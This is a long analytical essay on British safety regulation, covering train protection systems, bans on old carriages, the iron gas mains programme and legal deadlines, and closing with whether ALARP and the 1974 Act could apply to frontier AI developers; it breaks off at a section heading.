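Above 74 mph, TPWS slows the train but doesn't stop it in time. With the same brakes and layout, a train that passes the speed trap at *v* mph reaches the end of the overlap at

√(*v*² − 74²) mph.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) is designed to stop trains travelling at up to about 75 mph before they reach the danger point beyond a red signal. With the same braking, a train that starts at 100 mph would still be travelling at 67 mph at that point, and one that starts at 125 mph would be travelling at about 100 mph. In 2001 around a third of the network's mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph, and many trains could not brake at the assumed rate. An enhanced version, TPWS+, has extra loops and can control trains at up to 100 mph, a minister told the Lords (Hansard, 2000). TPWS doesn't fail safe, so a driver may not know that it has stopped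 working.

Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously supervises a train's speed. It calculates a safe speed from the distance to the next red signal or speed restriction, and brakes if the train exceeds it. The calculation requires the train's weight, length and braking power. According to ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling*, the system may brake too late if someone enters the wrong figures, a particular worry with freight trains because their make-up changes. (ORR, the Office of Rail and Road, took over railway safety from HSE.) The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the modern standard form of ATP. In its more advanced versions, the driver's instructions appear on a screen in the cab and the railway no longer needs trackside signals.

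| | AWS | TPWS | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it brakes | The driver ignores the warning | The train passes a protected red signal, or approaches it too fast | The train exceeds the safe speed at any point |
| Southall, 1997 | Switched off | Would not have prevented it | Would have prevented it, but was not in use |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | Did not prevent it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |

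### From Clapham to Ladbroke Grove

In December 1988, a signalling fault at Clapham Junction in London caused a collision that killed 35 people. No train protection system could have prevented it, because the signal was wrong. Even so, Anthony Hidden's inquiry recommended fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the network after trials on the Great Western and Chiltern lines. Another fatal crash, at Purley in March 1989, added to the pressure to fit ATP. Eves, who worked at HSE, recalls in *Railways* that "inquiry after inquiry" had recommended it.

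The government dropped the national plan in 1995 because of its cost. British Rail had estimated the costs and benefits in a report sent to the Commons Library in July 1994. By February 2000 a minister thought these estimates would need recalculating for any specific proposal (Hansard, 2000). The cost per life saved depended heavily on which system the railway chose, how soon it was installed and how much risk was left for it to remove.

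TPWS was the cheaper substitute for ATP. It was also better suited to retrofitting, because it reused much of the AWS equipment already on trains, which saved space in old cabs and avoided a lot of rewiring. However, it inherited the reliability problems of AWS, and by the time trials began in 1998, it was much more complex and expensive than its designers had first proposed.

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The high-speed train had automatic train protection (ATP), but it was not in use, and the Automatic Warning System (AWS) was switched off because of a known fault. Great Western's trains were developing almost ten AWS faults a week. The company already had a system that would have prevented the accident, so the crash is poor evidence that the railway had refused to buy enough safety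 equipment. Great Western had come close to abandoning ATP before the crash made it bring the system into full use.

Cost mattered more at Ladbroke Grove, in west London. On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal and the train collided almost head-on with a Great Western high-speed train, killing 31 people. The track was part of the ATP trial, but Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit the system to its trains. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, investigated the crash and called that decision "reasonable", Railway Gazette reported.

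That finding fits the rule in *Edwards* that an owner must weigh risk against sacrifice before the accident. It also shows that a company can make a defensible decision about a retrofit and still run the train that causes the disaster.

Other people blamed the structure of the industry. After privatisation in the mid-1990s, one company owned the track, others ran the trains and others owned the trains. The Independent reported that most observers thought the basic problem was the lack of a single authority that could insist on ATP. ATP equipment on the track is worth nothing until other companies fit their trains, so each company could reasonably find its own share of the work poor value.

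### The duty in the 1999 Regulations

Ministers made the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 on 30 July 1999, after the Southall rail crash but before the one at Ladbroke Grove. Most of the regulations came into force on 30 January 2000. Regulation 3 bans anyone from operating a train, and whoever controls the track from allowing it, unless a train protection system is in service on both the train and the track.

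"Train protection system" means equipment that controls a train's speed throughout its journey (ATP) where installing such equipment is reasonably practicable. Elsewhere, it means equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes certain red signals or approaches certain places too fast, which in practice is TPWS. Companies cannot avoid this minimum requirement by arguing that it costs too much.

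HSE's *Train protection systems and Mark I rolling stock* explains where the minimum applies:

- It covers signals where a train that ran past a red could hit an oncoming, crossing or converging train, even if such a collision is unlikely. It does not cover signals where the only danger is running into the back of another train on the same track.
- It covers the approach to a speed restriction if trains may be travelling at 60 mph or more and must slow by at least a third.
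- It covers the buffers at the end of passenger platforms.

Companies needed an installation programme that HSE had approved by 30 January 2000, and had to have the system fully in service by 1 January 2004. Railways with a top speed of 25 mph or less were exempt, which left out most heritage lines. London Underground and three urban railways could keep their older automatic train stops. HSE could also grant other exemptions, with conditions and time limits. (The same Regulations set dates for withdrawing old carriages.)

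HSE advised that new high-speed lines should always have ATP, the higher level of protection, and that companies should consider it in major signalling work. On ordinary existing lines, companies had to decide whether ATP was reasonably practicable, and a court could later disagree with them.

The Regulations also cover running a train with a broken protection system, which is close to what happened at Southall. The company commits an offence unless it can prove that it could not reasonably have repaired the fault sooner and that it took suitable measures to reduce the risk. If the fault is on the train, the train may finish the journey it was making when the fault was discovered, or travel without passengers for repair.

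### The Uff and Cullen inquiry

Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, then held a joint inquiry into train protection with Cullen. Their report was published on 29 March 2001, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. TPWS was already compulsory and companies had started to fit it, but the government told the inquiry that it would consider any recommendation, including one to abandon TPWS.

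There was a serious case for abandoning TPWS. It would cost more than £450 million, and the inquiry expected it to cut the likelihood of deaths from trains passing red signals by only about two-thirds. New European rules already meant that many lines would eventually need ETCS, and TPWS didn't comply with them, so the railway would be spending money on equipment it planned to remove.

Uff and Cullen kept TPWS because they found that cancelling it would not make ETCS arrive any sooner. ETCS would take years to install, and there were few signalling engineers to do the work. Without TPWS, most trains would have had only AWS during those years. Uff and Cullen also decided against extending the British Rail form of ATP, which was ageing, unreliable on the Great Western line and incompatible with ETCS.

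The inquiry did not compare the systems by cost per life saved. It was not asked whether either system passed a cost-benefit test and gave no view, but it expected any future automatic train protection (ATP) to cost many times more than such a test would justify. It still supported the European Train Control System (ETCS), partly because ministers had to take account of public reaction to disasters. Taxpayers would pay for most of it, and it was for government to decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere on the railways or on the roads.

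According to Hansard (2002), HSE's assessment of the 1999 Regulations valued preventing a rail death at £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices, which a minister equated with about £3.46 million in 2002–03. This was far above the roughly £1 million HSE used elsewhere, and by 2002 HSE no longer encouraged using a higher figure. A BBC (2003) report put the cost of preventing a death with TPWS at £10 million.

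Dividing £450 million by £10 million suggests that TPWS was expected to prevent about 45 deaths, or one and a half times the toll at Ladbroke Grove. The disproportion factor depends on the value of a life:

| Value of preventing a death | Disproportion factor for TPWS |
|---|---|
| £3.46 million (the rail figure) | 2.9 |
| £1 million (HSE's general figure) | 10 |

Even TPWS, the cheap system, was therefore a marginal case. The law clearly required it if gross disproportion began at a factor of 10 and the rail figure was right, but an operator using the general figure could have argued that it was only just required. The BBC figure is second-hand and its assumptions are unknown, so the true factor might be well outside this range. The Regulations made the argument irrelevant, as the 1989 regulations on pipeline valves had done in the North Sea.

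The inquiry wanted the same method for ETCS, because it did not trust the industry to fit the system in time. British Rail had needed about three decades to install AWS, and the ATP trials had gone badly. Passenger groups feared that once the companies had paid for TPWS they would put off ETCS until their signals and trains wore out, which could take another 30 years. Uff and Cullen therefore proposed a legal timetable:

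- the East Coast and Great Western main lines by 2006, with the West Coast line keeping to its existing plan
- every line with trains running at more than 100 mph by 2008
- every train running at more than 100 mph by 2010.

They also wanted powers to extend ETCS to slower lines where safety justified it. Ministers never turned the timetable into law. By May 2002 the government's position was that ETCS would be introduced as companies built, upgraded or renewed lines, under the European rules (Hansard, 2002).

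### What TPWS achieved

By 2004, the railway had TPWS everywhere the law required, according to *Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)*, a technical account of the system. TPWS has performed better than Uff and Cullen expected. ORR cites estimates that it removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals on the main lines, and reports no main-line deaths from that cause since the Regulations came into force.

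*Train Protection Strategy* (2024), by the industry body the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), credits TPWS with a smaller reduction of 60%, but this figure also covers speeding and collisions with buffers. TPWS is less effective against speeding because it checks speed only at particular places. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the 85% is the fairer one to compare with the inquiry's two-thirds.

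A record of no deaths is limited evidence of how much risk TPWS removed, because fatal accidents were already rare. If they had continued at one every three years without TPWS, about seven would have happened in the 22 years since 2004. The chance of having none would be about 1 in 11 if TPWS had removed two-thirds of the risk, and about 1 in 3 if it had removed 85%. The record therefore favours the higher estimate without proving it. TPWS also contributed less to the first four years of the record, before its installation was complete.

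Drivers are also making fewer mistakes. They passed 288 red signals in 2023/24, less than half the 1999/2000 total, and RSSB classed 71 of those as potentially significant or severe. TPWS is not the only reason for the fall, because it mainly limits the consequences of a driver's mistake. The industry was also working on driver training, signal layouts and the investigation of each case.

Neither TPWS nor ETCS can do much about slippery rails. RSSB identifies poor grip as a factor in the collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig, in mid-Wales, in 2024. A passenger died at Talerddig, on a line that already had ETCS. ORR's record of no deaths evidently excludes that accident. Full protection relies on the brakes, just as TPWS does, so it would not have removed all the remaining 15%.

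### How far European train control has got

ORR's history describes TPWS as an interim measure not expected to last beyond 2009. In its 2024 strategy, RSSB expected the move to ETCS to take at least another 30 years, under a plan that was neither fully funded nor comprehensive. TPWS covered about 40% of the main-line network, mostly at high-risk places such as junctions, while ETCS and other forms of ATP covered only limited sections.

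The central London section of the Thameslink route has used ETCS with automatic driving since 2018. On the East Coast Main Line, which the inquiry wanted finished by 2006, commuter trains between Welwyn and Hitchin in Hertfordshire became the first passenger services to use in-cab signalling around the August bank holiday of 2026, according to Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026). High-speed services had still not started using it when Network Rail's *Grand Central fleet approval brings digitally-signalled high speed services closer* (2026) announced that one operator's trains had been approved to use ETCS. Britain is therefore about 20 years behind the inquiry's date on that line, most of which still has the old signals.

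TPWS was assumed to have a working life of ten years, but this has become several decades, much as a nuclear station's closing date moves. ORR does not treat the original compromise as final. Its *Train Protection Systems* (2024) tells companies that still rely on TPWS to look for reasonably practicable improvements, such as fitting it at more signals or near tunnels and viaducts, and to reconsider ATP as technology gets cheaper. Improvements to TPWS should not make the later move to ETCS harder.

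One improvement concerns drivers who reset TPWS after it has stopped the train and then carry on past the red signal. *Retrofitting In-Cab TPWS* describes RSSB's modelling of how much risk newer cab equipment would remove. RSSB calculated the benefit separately for each operator and fleet, first in 2008 and most recently in 2018. A company with an old fleet can therefore no longer rely on a national average to decide whether the equipment is worth fitting.

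The delay to ETCS has also raised the question of whether a line could lose protection it already had. The Great Western line had kept its ATP from the trials. Smart (2015) compared that system with an enhanced TPWS, to help others decide whether TPWS could be used if ETCS was not ready in time. Replacing working ATP with a lesser system would be a form of reverse ALARP. It would be hard to defend under the 1999 Regulations, because a system that companies have run for years is plainly practicable to install.

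### Whether the stopgap delayed the better system

One view is that the cheap TPWS retrofit saved most of the lives at stake, and did so sooner than ETCS would have. The other is that it removed the pressure to install ETCS and left Britain with a second-best system for decades. Both sides can cite ORR (2021), which explained in its response to a report by Pam Warren, a survivor of Ladbroke Grove, that TPWS had cut the risk so much that installing ETCS "purely as a train protection system" was not reasonably practicable.

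This is the same problem as that of the gas detectors and the shut-off valve, but on a national scale. If TPWS removed 85% of the risk, ETCS can remove at most the remaining 15%, so its ratio of cost to safety benefit is almost seven times what it would have been without TPWS. If TPWS had performed only as well as the inquiry expected, the ratio would have tripled.

Under HSE's old rule of judging every option against the same baseline, ETCS and TPWS would both have been compared in 2001 with a railway that had only AWS. This would probably not have changed the outcome, because the inquiry expected ATP to cost many times more than a cost-benefit test would justify. The government had also rejected ATP in 1995, before TPWS was available to weaken the case for ATP.

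Suppose that cancelling TPWS had brought ETCS to the whole network by 2010, and that ETCS removed all the risk. The railway would have run with AWS alone from 2004 to 2010. If TPWS removes 85% of the risk, those six years without it would have added 5.1 years' worth of the original risk. After 2010, ETCS would have removed 0.15 of a year's risk more than TPWS each year, so it would have taken 34 years to make up the difference. Cancelling TPWS would have saved lives overall only after 2044, even if TPWS were never replaced by anything better.

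Using the inquiry's estimate of two-thirds, the switch would have broken even in 2022. This makes the decision much closer, and someone who believed that estimate in 2001 could reasonably have wanted to wait for ETCS. But the inquiry's 2010 date applied only to the fastest trains, and the East Coast line's progress makes it look very optimistic even for them. With a date of 2020 and the 85% figure, the early switch would not have broken even until after 2100.

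The evidence therefore favours fitting TPWS when the railway did, but it does not justify the later handling of its replacement. Uff and Cullen recommended both a quick stopgap and a legal deadline for replacing it, but ministers kept only the stopgap. Between 2002 and 2005 the authorities closed the recommendations about ETCS on the basis of the industry's plans at the time. Warren judged in 2021 that four of them were still unmet, but ORR disagreed. The state of the railways in 2026 supports Warren's view, because the planned work has slipped by decades.

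A deadline for ETCS would have cost a great deal for a modest gain in safety, so ministers had a case for refusing one. The case for replacing worn-out signals with the same old design was weaker, because ETCS costs far less when a company has to replace the signalling anyway. ETCS can also let more trains use the line, and that benefit can be set against its cost. ORR has projected that 65% of trackside signalling would reach the end of its life within 15 years, which would increase the volume of renewals five or six times.

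The law requires ETCS on new trains and high-speed lines. On other lines the requirement generally applies only when the work changes what the train protection does, so a company may be able to replace old equipment like for like. New signalling lasts 30 to 40 years, and RSSB warns that renewing it with the old protection could delay ATP by about as long. A company renewing its signalling is choosing a new installation rather than retrofitting an old one, so ORR would have good reason to hold it to the standard for new lines.

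## Legal deadlines for upgrading or withdrawing old equipment

The railways installed TPWS by its legal deadline, but most lines still lack ETCS, which had no deadline. A fixed deadline also led operators to fit shutdown valves to every North Sea riser that needed one. When a deadline applies, operators don't have to work out whether the upgrade is worth its cost at a particular site, only how to finish it in time.

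### Why lawmakers set a date

Separate judgements are wasteful when many owners have the same equipment, because each owner pays for its own analysis. Two owners with identical hazards can also reach opposite answers, and an owner who upgrades voluntarily has higher costs than a competitor who refuses.

A legal deadline also stops owners from repeatedly using a short remaining life as a reason not to improve their equipment, as the reactor owner did while extending the plant's life five years at a time. A law requiring the shutdown system by 2030 would end that argument. But when equipment must be withdrawn in four years, its remaining life really is short, so its owner has a sound reason to refuse improvements in the meantime.

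Deadlines also help address public concern. After a gas explosion in a family home, ministers want to be able to say when the danger will end, and case-by-case judgements by inspectors don't give them a date. Suppliers need dates too, because a contractor won't train hundreds of pipe-layers without some confidence that the work will come.

Most of these rules have a cut-off date, after which using the old equipment is an offence, and a transition period before it, which gives owners time to do the work. An exemption power lets the regulator excuse particular owners, usually with conditions and a time limit. Interim measures reduce the risk while the old equipment stays in use. Two British cases combine these parts differently:

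| Part | Old railway carriages | Iron gas mains |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 2003 for Mark 1 carriages, 2005 for hinged doors without central locking | 2032 |
| Transition period | About three and a half years, or five and a half for doors | 30 years |
| Exemption power | The regulator can exempt any operator or vehicle | HSE approves each operator's programme, and following it gives a defence in court |
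| Interim measures | Devices to stop carriages riding over each other | Replacing the riskiest pipes first |

### Mark 1 carriages and slam doors

The Mark 1 carriage has a strong underframe with a weaker passenger compartment on top. In a collision, one carriage's underframe could ride up over the next and crush the people in that carriage. Passengers could also open the hinged "slam doors" while the train was moving.

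According to the High Court judgment in *West Coast Railway Company Ltd v Office of Rail and Road* (Thornton, 2023), about 2,300 Mark 1 vehicles, dating mainly from 1959 to 1974, still carried passengers on the main network in the late 1990s, mostly for three commuter companies. Falls from their doors usually killed two to four people a year, and open doors struck many more people on platforms. Central locking, which lets one member of staff lock every door at once, clearly worked, as slam-door deaths had dropped from about 18 a year to about 3 after all InterCity trains got it.

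*The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* banned Mark 1 carriages from 1 January 2003. Owners could keep them until 1 January 2005 if they fitted devices to stop one underframe riding over another. This was a sensible way to handle the short-life problem, because owners who paid for the interim measure got two more years of use. From 2005 the Regulations also banned carriages with hinged passenger doors, unless the doors had central locking. Neither ban applied to trains that carried no fare-paying passengers.

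A rough calculation suggests that the ban on unlocked doors required little more than ALARP would have. Heritage operators later paid up to £26,250 a carriage for central locking, and at that price fitting it to 2,300 carriages would cost about £60 million. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, preventing three a year is worth £6 million a year, so the cost would be twice the benefit even if the carriages had only five years left. Many commuter carriages had a door beside every row of seats, which would raise the cost, but it could rise fivefold before it reached ten times the benefit.

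The commuter companies withdrew their slam-door trains, and by 2014 the rail regulator, ORR, thought the door ban had achieved its purpose and could be repealed. Two passengers later died after putting their heads out of the windows of moving trains, one on the Gatwick Express in 2016 and one on a Great Western train in 2018. Neither death involved an open door, and the ban does not cover windows, but the accidents led ORR to look again at the old carriages still in use. Most of these belonged to heritage tour companies operating under exemptions.

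### West Coast Railways and the end of its exemption

West Coast Railways, which runs the Jacobite train from Fort William to Mallaig, is the largest of these companies. Stewards on the company's carriages bolt each door from the inside. In 2012 ORR gave the company an exemption that ran until 31 March 2023. In 2019 ORR warned heritage operators not to expect another, partly because it found that parts for central locking had become easier to obtain.

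The company applied anyway in 2021. It put the cost at about £30,000 a carriage for more than 130 carriages, or at least £3 million. Its lawyers later raised this to £7 million by including lost revenue, and claimed a further £50 million loss to the wider economy. They called the risk "vanishingly small".

ORR refused in January 2023 and again in March. The company had not calculated how likely a death was, and had assumed in its risk assessment that stewards would make an accident less severe, when they could only make one less likely. Stewards can also fail. One of the company's trains left York with a door open in 2020, and in 2022 a passenger got past a steward and out of a moving train at Reading, where platform staff caught him. ORR accepted that central locking would cost a significant amount, but held that cost could affect only how long the company took to do the work, not whether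 it had to.

The company challenged the refusal in the High Court on five grounds, including that ORR had misread the Regulations and interfered disproportionately with its property. It argued that the ban was meant for busy commuter trains. Thornton rejected all five on 22 December 2023. She held that the Regulations cover any carriage and that an operator who wants an exemption must show that its own method is safe enough.

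The judge departed slightly from the ALARP rule on affordability. She agreed that a safety standard can't vary with an operator's ability to pay, but accepted that affordability could matter when a court weighs the effect on property rights. This did not help the company, because adding £10 to the average Jacobite return fare of £46.58 would raise about £1 million a year, and the company could do the work in winter, when the train doesn't run.

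The comparison between cost and benefit is the weakest part of the reasoning. ORR calculated that fitting four trains, the most it thought a heritage operator ran in a day, would cost £1.39 million, less than the £2.02 million value of preventing a death, and the judge found this persuasive. But that comparison justifies the expense only if the measure saves a life, and ORR had not estimated the chance of that. Fitting the company's whole fleet would also cost £3.9 million at the company's own price per carriage.

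The missing estimate would probably have supported ORR's case. If the locks last 20 years and gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, the fleet's locks would have to prevent at least £3.9 million ÷ (10 × £2.02 million) = 0.19 deaths over that period, or about one death a century. The York and Reading incidents happened less than two years apart. If one in a hundred such incidents killed somebody, the locks would meet that threshold. Even if the locks cost £7 million, about one in 70 would be enough.

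The company kept operating during the case under temporary exemptions, including one that ORR (2023) granted with conditions. ORR withdrew that exemption in July, after a whistle-blower's report and two unannounced inspections of the Jacobite, and accepted the company's changes in August. The last temporary exemption ended on 29 February 2024 (Steam Railway, 2024), and Railnews (2024) reported in March that the Jacobite had stopped running.

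The Jacobite restarted on 15 April with centrally locked carriages, shorter trains and one service a day, RailAdvent reported. West Coast Railways still wanted an exemption for its usual carriages, and *West Coast Railways dispute rumbles on* (City, University of London, 2024) found no sign of a settlement that September. But the closure the company had warned of did not happen. In November 2026 its website, *UK's Leading Special Trains Operator*, was advertising a 2027 Jacobite season with morning and afternoon departures.

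### Thirty years to replace the iron gas mains

One company, Transco, owned nearly all the old gas mains. In 2001 it had about 91,000 kilometres of iron pipe within 30 metres of buildings, some of it more than a century old. Cast iron snaps when the ground moves, and ductile iron, a more flexible kind, corrodes. The Health and Safety Commission's *Proposals for amendments to the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996* (2002) reported that, in an average year, about 23,000 pipe failures let gas into buildings 600 times, causing three or four major fires or explosions and killing one or two people.

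Replacement of iron gas mains had begun in 1977, with the riskiest pipes first and no end date. Together with better emergency response, it cut major incidents from about 25 a year in the 1970s to 3.5. But the pace had dropped to 1,840 kilometres a year, and at that rate the work would take another 51 years. The remaining cast iron was also breaking slightly more often per kilometre. Transco could soon have used its method of ranking pipes by risk to justify replacing only a few hundred kilometres a year.

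The law was also unworkable. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 require operators to keep pipelines in good repair, whether or not this is reasonably practicable. Transco could therefore commit an offence whenever an old pipe broke, even if nobody could have predicted the break. It could not replace 91,000 kilometres of pipe at once.

HSE agreed a finite programme with Transco in 2001, and an amendment in 2003 gave it legal force. An operator must follow its approved programme so far as is practicable. If a pipe in the programme fails, the operator has a defence unless it knew or should have known that the pipe needed immediate attention. Anyone hurt by the failure can still sue for damages.

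HSE considered three lengths for the programme. Transco supplied the costs, at 2001 prices:

| Length | Main rate (km a year) | Total cost | Net present cost | HSE's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2,650 | £15.1 billion | £5.8 billion | The least that would comply with the 1974 Act |
| 30 years | 3,580 | £15.8 billion | £6.5 billion | Practicable |
| 25 years | 4,300 | £16.0 billion | £7.3 billion | Not achievable |

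The 35-year rate was Transco's average since 1977, which HSE treated as good evidence of what was reasonably practicable. Transco would have struggled to find enough trained workers for a 25-year programme, and the roadworks would have exceeded anything the public had put up with before.

On known risks alone, choosing 30 years over 35 looks like very poor value. It would cost about £650 million more and avoid about four major incidents, or about £160 million per incident. The previous 60 incidents had killed 27 people, so at that rate four would kill about two. The extra cost is some £360 million per death prevented, compared with the £1 million or so at which HSE valued preventing a death.

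HSE justified the money as an insurance premium. Nobody could inspect the pipes without digging them up, and parts of the network might wear out suddenly within 20 or 30 years. HSE's example was an emergency replacement of 27,000 kilometres in two years, about four times the fastest rate Transco had achieved. This would cost £12.1 billion, or £2.8 billion to £3.8 billion in present value if it happened 20 to 25 years later. If the faster programme prevented such an emergency, the premium would pay for itself if the emergency's probability was about 17% to 23%. If the programme only made the emergency smaller, saving £1.3 billion, the probability would have to be 50%. HSE gave no probability, so the decision was a judgement about an unknown risk.

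Gas customers pay for the programme because Ofgem, the economic regulator, agreed to take it into account when capping Transco's prices, which removed Transco's strongest reason to resist.

### Keeping the date only for the smaller pipes

Ten years on, HSE and Ofgem commissioned a review from the consultancy CEPA. *HSE/Ofgem* (CEPA, 2011) found mixed evidence that the programme had worked. The network companies' data were incomplete and inconsistent, partly because the programme did not specify what they should record. Because the target was set in kilometres and years, the companies had little reason to measure whether the risk was falling.

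The review also concluded that large pipes were less dangerous to the public than small ones. From 2013 HSE therefore kept the deadline only for pipes up to 8 inches across. Companies must deal with pipes between 8 and 18 inches if their risk score passes a threshold. They monitor pipes of 18 inches or more and replace them where their condition or a cost-benefit analysis justifies it. Risk had always determined the order of the work, and it now also determined whether some pipes needed replacing.

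This brought back the problems of case-by-case judgement. HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* (2024) found that risk scores predicted gas leaks into buildings well, but that companies misused them for medium-sized pipes. They divided one person's risk among several people in several buildings, and assessed each pipe separately even where a house stood near more than one. Both mistakes understate the risk and so leave more pipes below the threshold.

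The review found that total failures fell between 2013 and 2023 as companies removed iron pipes, but failures per kilometre of remaining iron pipe rose slightly. Companies may have been removing the wrong pipes, or too few to keep up with decay.

HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031* keeps the end-of-2032 deadline for small pipes. In it, HSE tells companies to correct the faults in their risk method and to extend leak monitoring in stages to every iron pipe. The policy gives no total for the programme's cost to date because HSE tracks kilometres of pipe and leaves spending to Ofgem. The remaining work is becoming more expensive. Wales & West Utilities, one of Transco's successors, attributes this to the location and materials of the remaining pipes and to more open-trench digging.

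### The case against deadlines

A fair criticism of fixed deadlines is that they make owners spend money on small risks. A gas company must remove a sound 6-inch pipe by 2032 even if its risk score is very low, although the same money might prevent more deaths elsewhere. This is partly justified because digging up a whole street once can be cheaper than returning for each pipe as its score rises. HSE has also shown that a regulator can drop the deadline where it brings little benefit.

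The cost argument against replacing iron gas pipes gets stronger if Britain stops heating homes with gas, because a new pipe might then have only a short useful life. A company can meet the deadline without laying a new pipe by closing a main that nobody needs, because HSE counts an iron pipe as decommissioned once it no longer carries gas.

A shortage of engineers is a more serious objection. If every owner has the same deadline, they all need the same engineers at once, and hurried work is dangerous. HSE rejected the 25-year programme largely for this reason. The usual remedy is to announce the date early and increase the work gradually, as Transco did over five years. ORR allowed something similar for carriages when Locomotive Services, a competitor of West Coast Railways, fitted its locks over six years on a timetable agreed with the regulator.

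The door ban shows how an exemption can outlast its purpose. The ban took effect in 2005, yet West Coast Railways ran trains without central locking until 2024, and ORR was still exempting another heritage operator, SRPS Railtours, 20 years after the deadline (ORR, 2025). Refusing all exemptions in 2005 would have been harsh on small companies whose trains had caused few of the deaths. But West Coast Railways' 2012 exemption lasted more than ten years, and the company still had no plan to fit the locks when it ended.

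Lawmakers can avoid this by making the plan a condition of the extra time. In Northern Ireland, *The Railway Safety Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2007* (2007) let operators keep unlocked doors until the end of that year only if they had an approved programme to fit locks or rebuild the carriages. ORR later adopted much the same approach, telling RAIL (2024) that West Coast Railways could "in theory" have a new exemption if it agreed a timetable for the work.

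## How far an AI model in service resembles existing plant

Regulations require railway and gas companies to remove certain old equipment by set dates. Parliament has passed no similar legislation for the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, and no UK statute sets an ALARP duty specifically for them. Developers of these models face a similar problem to plant operators when a better safeguard appears after a model has entered service. The concession for existing plant is a useful guide only if a model in service is enough like a plant, and it matters in court only if the ALARP duty applies to developers at all.

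### Whether the 1974 Act reaches a developer

The duty would most likely apply to an AI model through section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which protects people outside an employer's workforce. Its wording does not confine it to factories. A company that offers a chatbot is an employer running a business, and if a user poisons somebody with the chatbot's help, the business has arguably affected the victim. Prosecutors would not have to wait for a poisoning. In the Science Museum case (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction because bacteria from the museum's cooling towers might have reached passers-by, although nobody had proved they did.

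The argument has weak points. A developer could say that the poisoner caused the risk, and the section covers only health and safety, not fraud or breaches of privacy. Geography is the biggest obstacle, because the Act applies to work in Great Britain and some work offshore. A company that trains and runs its model in California does not obviously conduct its business in Britain when somebody in Leeds types a question. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes them as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach.

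HSE has a stronger legal basis for regulating employers who use AI. In *AI and HSE's regulatory remit*, HSE reasons that the Act applies whatever the technology because it sets goals without prescribing methods. A chemical company that uses a model to plan maintenance must therefore assess the risk, including the risk of cyber attack, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27.

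HSE calls the scope of section 3 "very broad" but uses a policy to decide when to enforce it. Under HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, inspectors generally give less priority to cases outside HSE's own programmes and take account of other regulators' responsibilities. A case in which a member of the public was harmed through a chatbot at home would probably fall outside those programmes.

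Section 6 of the Act, which places duties on designers and suppliers of work equipment, may apply further up the supply chain. In a parliamentary answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government said that the section covers AI and machine learning software, and that suppliers must devise tests good enough to show that their product is safe. A British firm that resells an American model to refineries might therefore owe the duty even if the American developer does not. Suppliers must also pass on new information about serious risks, but the section does not require them to improve products they have already sold. A company that hosts a model supplies it afresh every day, so a court might apply the design duty to each day's service, though the drafters of the 1974 Act had no reason to consider this.

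Civil law may fill some of the gap. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks somebody who creates a source of danger may be liable when another person misuses AI. But victims can usually claim damages only after the harm, and developers can try to pass the liability on by contract to the businesses that use their models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to do this. A refinery that uses a model may therefore owe a clear legal duty to reduce its risks, while it is uncertain what duty the developer owes, even though only the developer can change the model.

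### Proposals to apply ALARP to AI

The idea of judging AI by ALARP predates the current generation of models. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended ALARP as a "third way" between two drafts of the EU law. One draft required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible", and the other "as far as technically feasible". EU legislators kept the second phrase for high-risk systems.

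Since 2024 most proposals have focused on the safety case, which the British offshore and nuclear industries already use to argue that a risk is ALARP. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer of a fairly weak model could argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, with a focus on loss of control.

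Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP itself to AI models in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem infinite, so no finite precaution would be enough if a model had even a negligible chance of causing one. They think ALARP eases this difficulty because the company responsible can stop adding precautions once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate.

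The gross disproportion test only works if the catastrophe has a finite value. At £2 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to £16,000 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £20 million to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely, so the test would be useless even with a finite value.

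According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing a safety case has bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system's retirement. They accept that many AI safety cases fall short of this, because developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe since they found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in tests.

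UK policy on AI safety law is unsettled. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, and lists the lack of any definition of acceptable risk among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever they are, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He feared that developers would withhold their best models from Britain. An offshore oil operator can't withdraw so easily, because the oil is under British waters.

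### What counts as the installation

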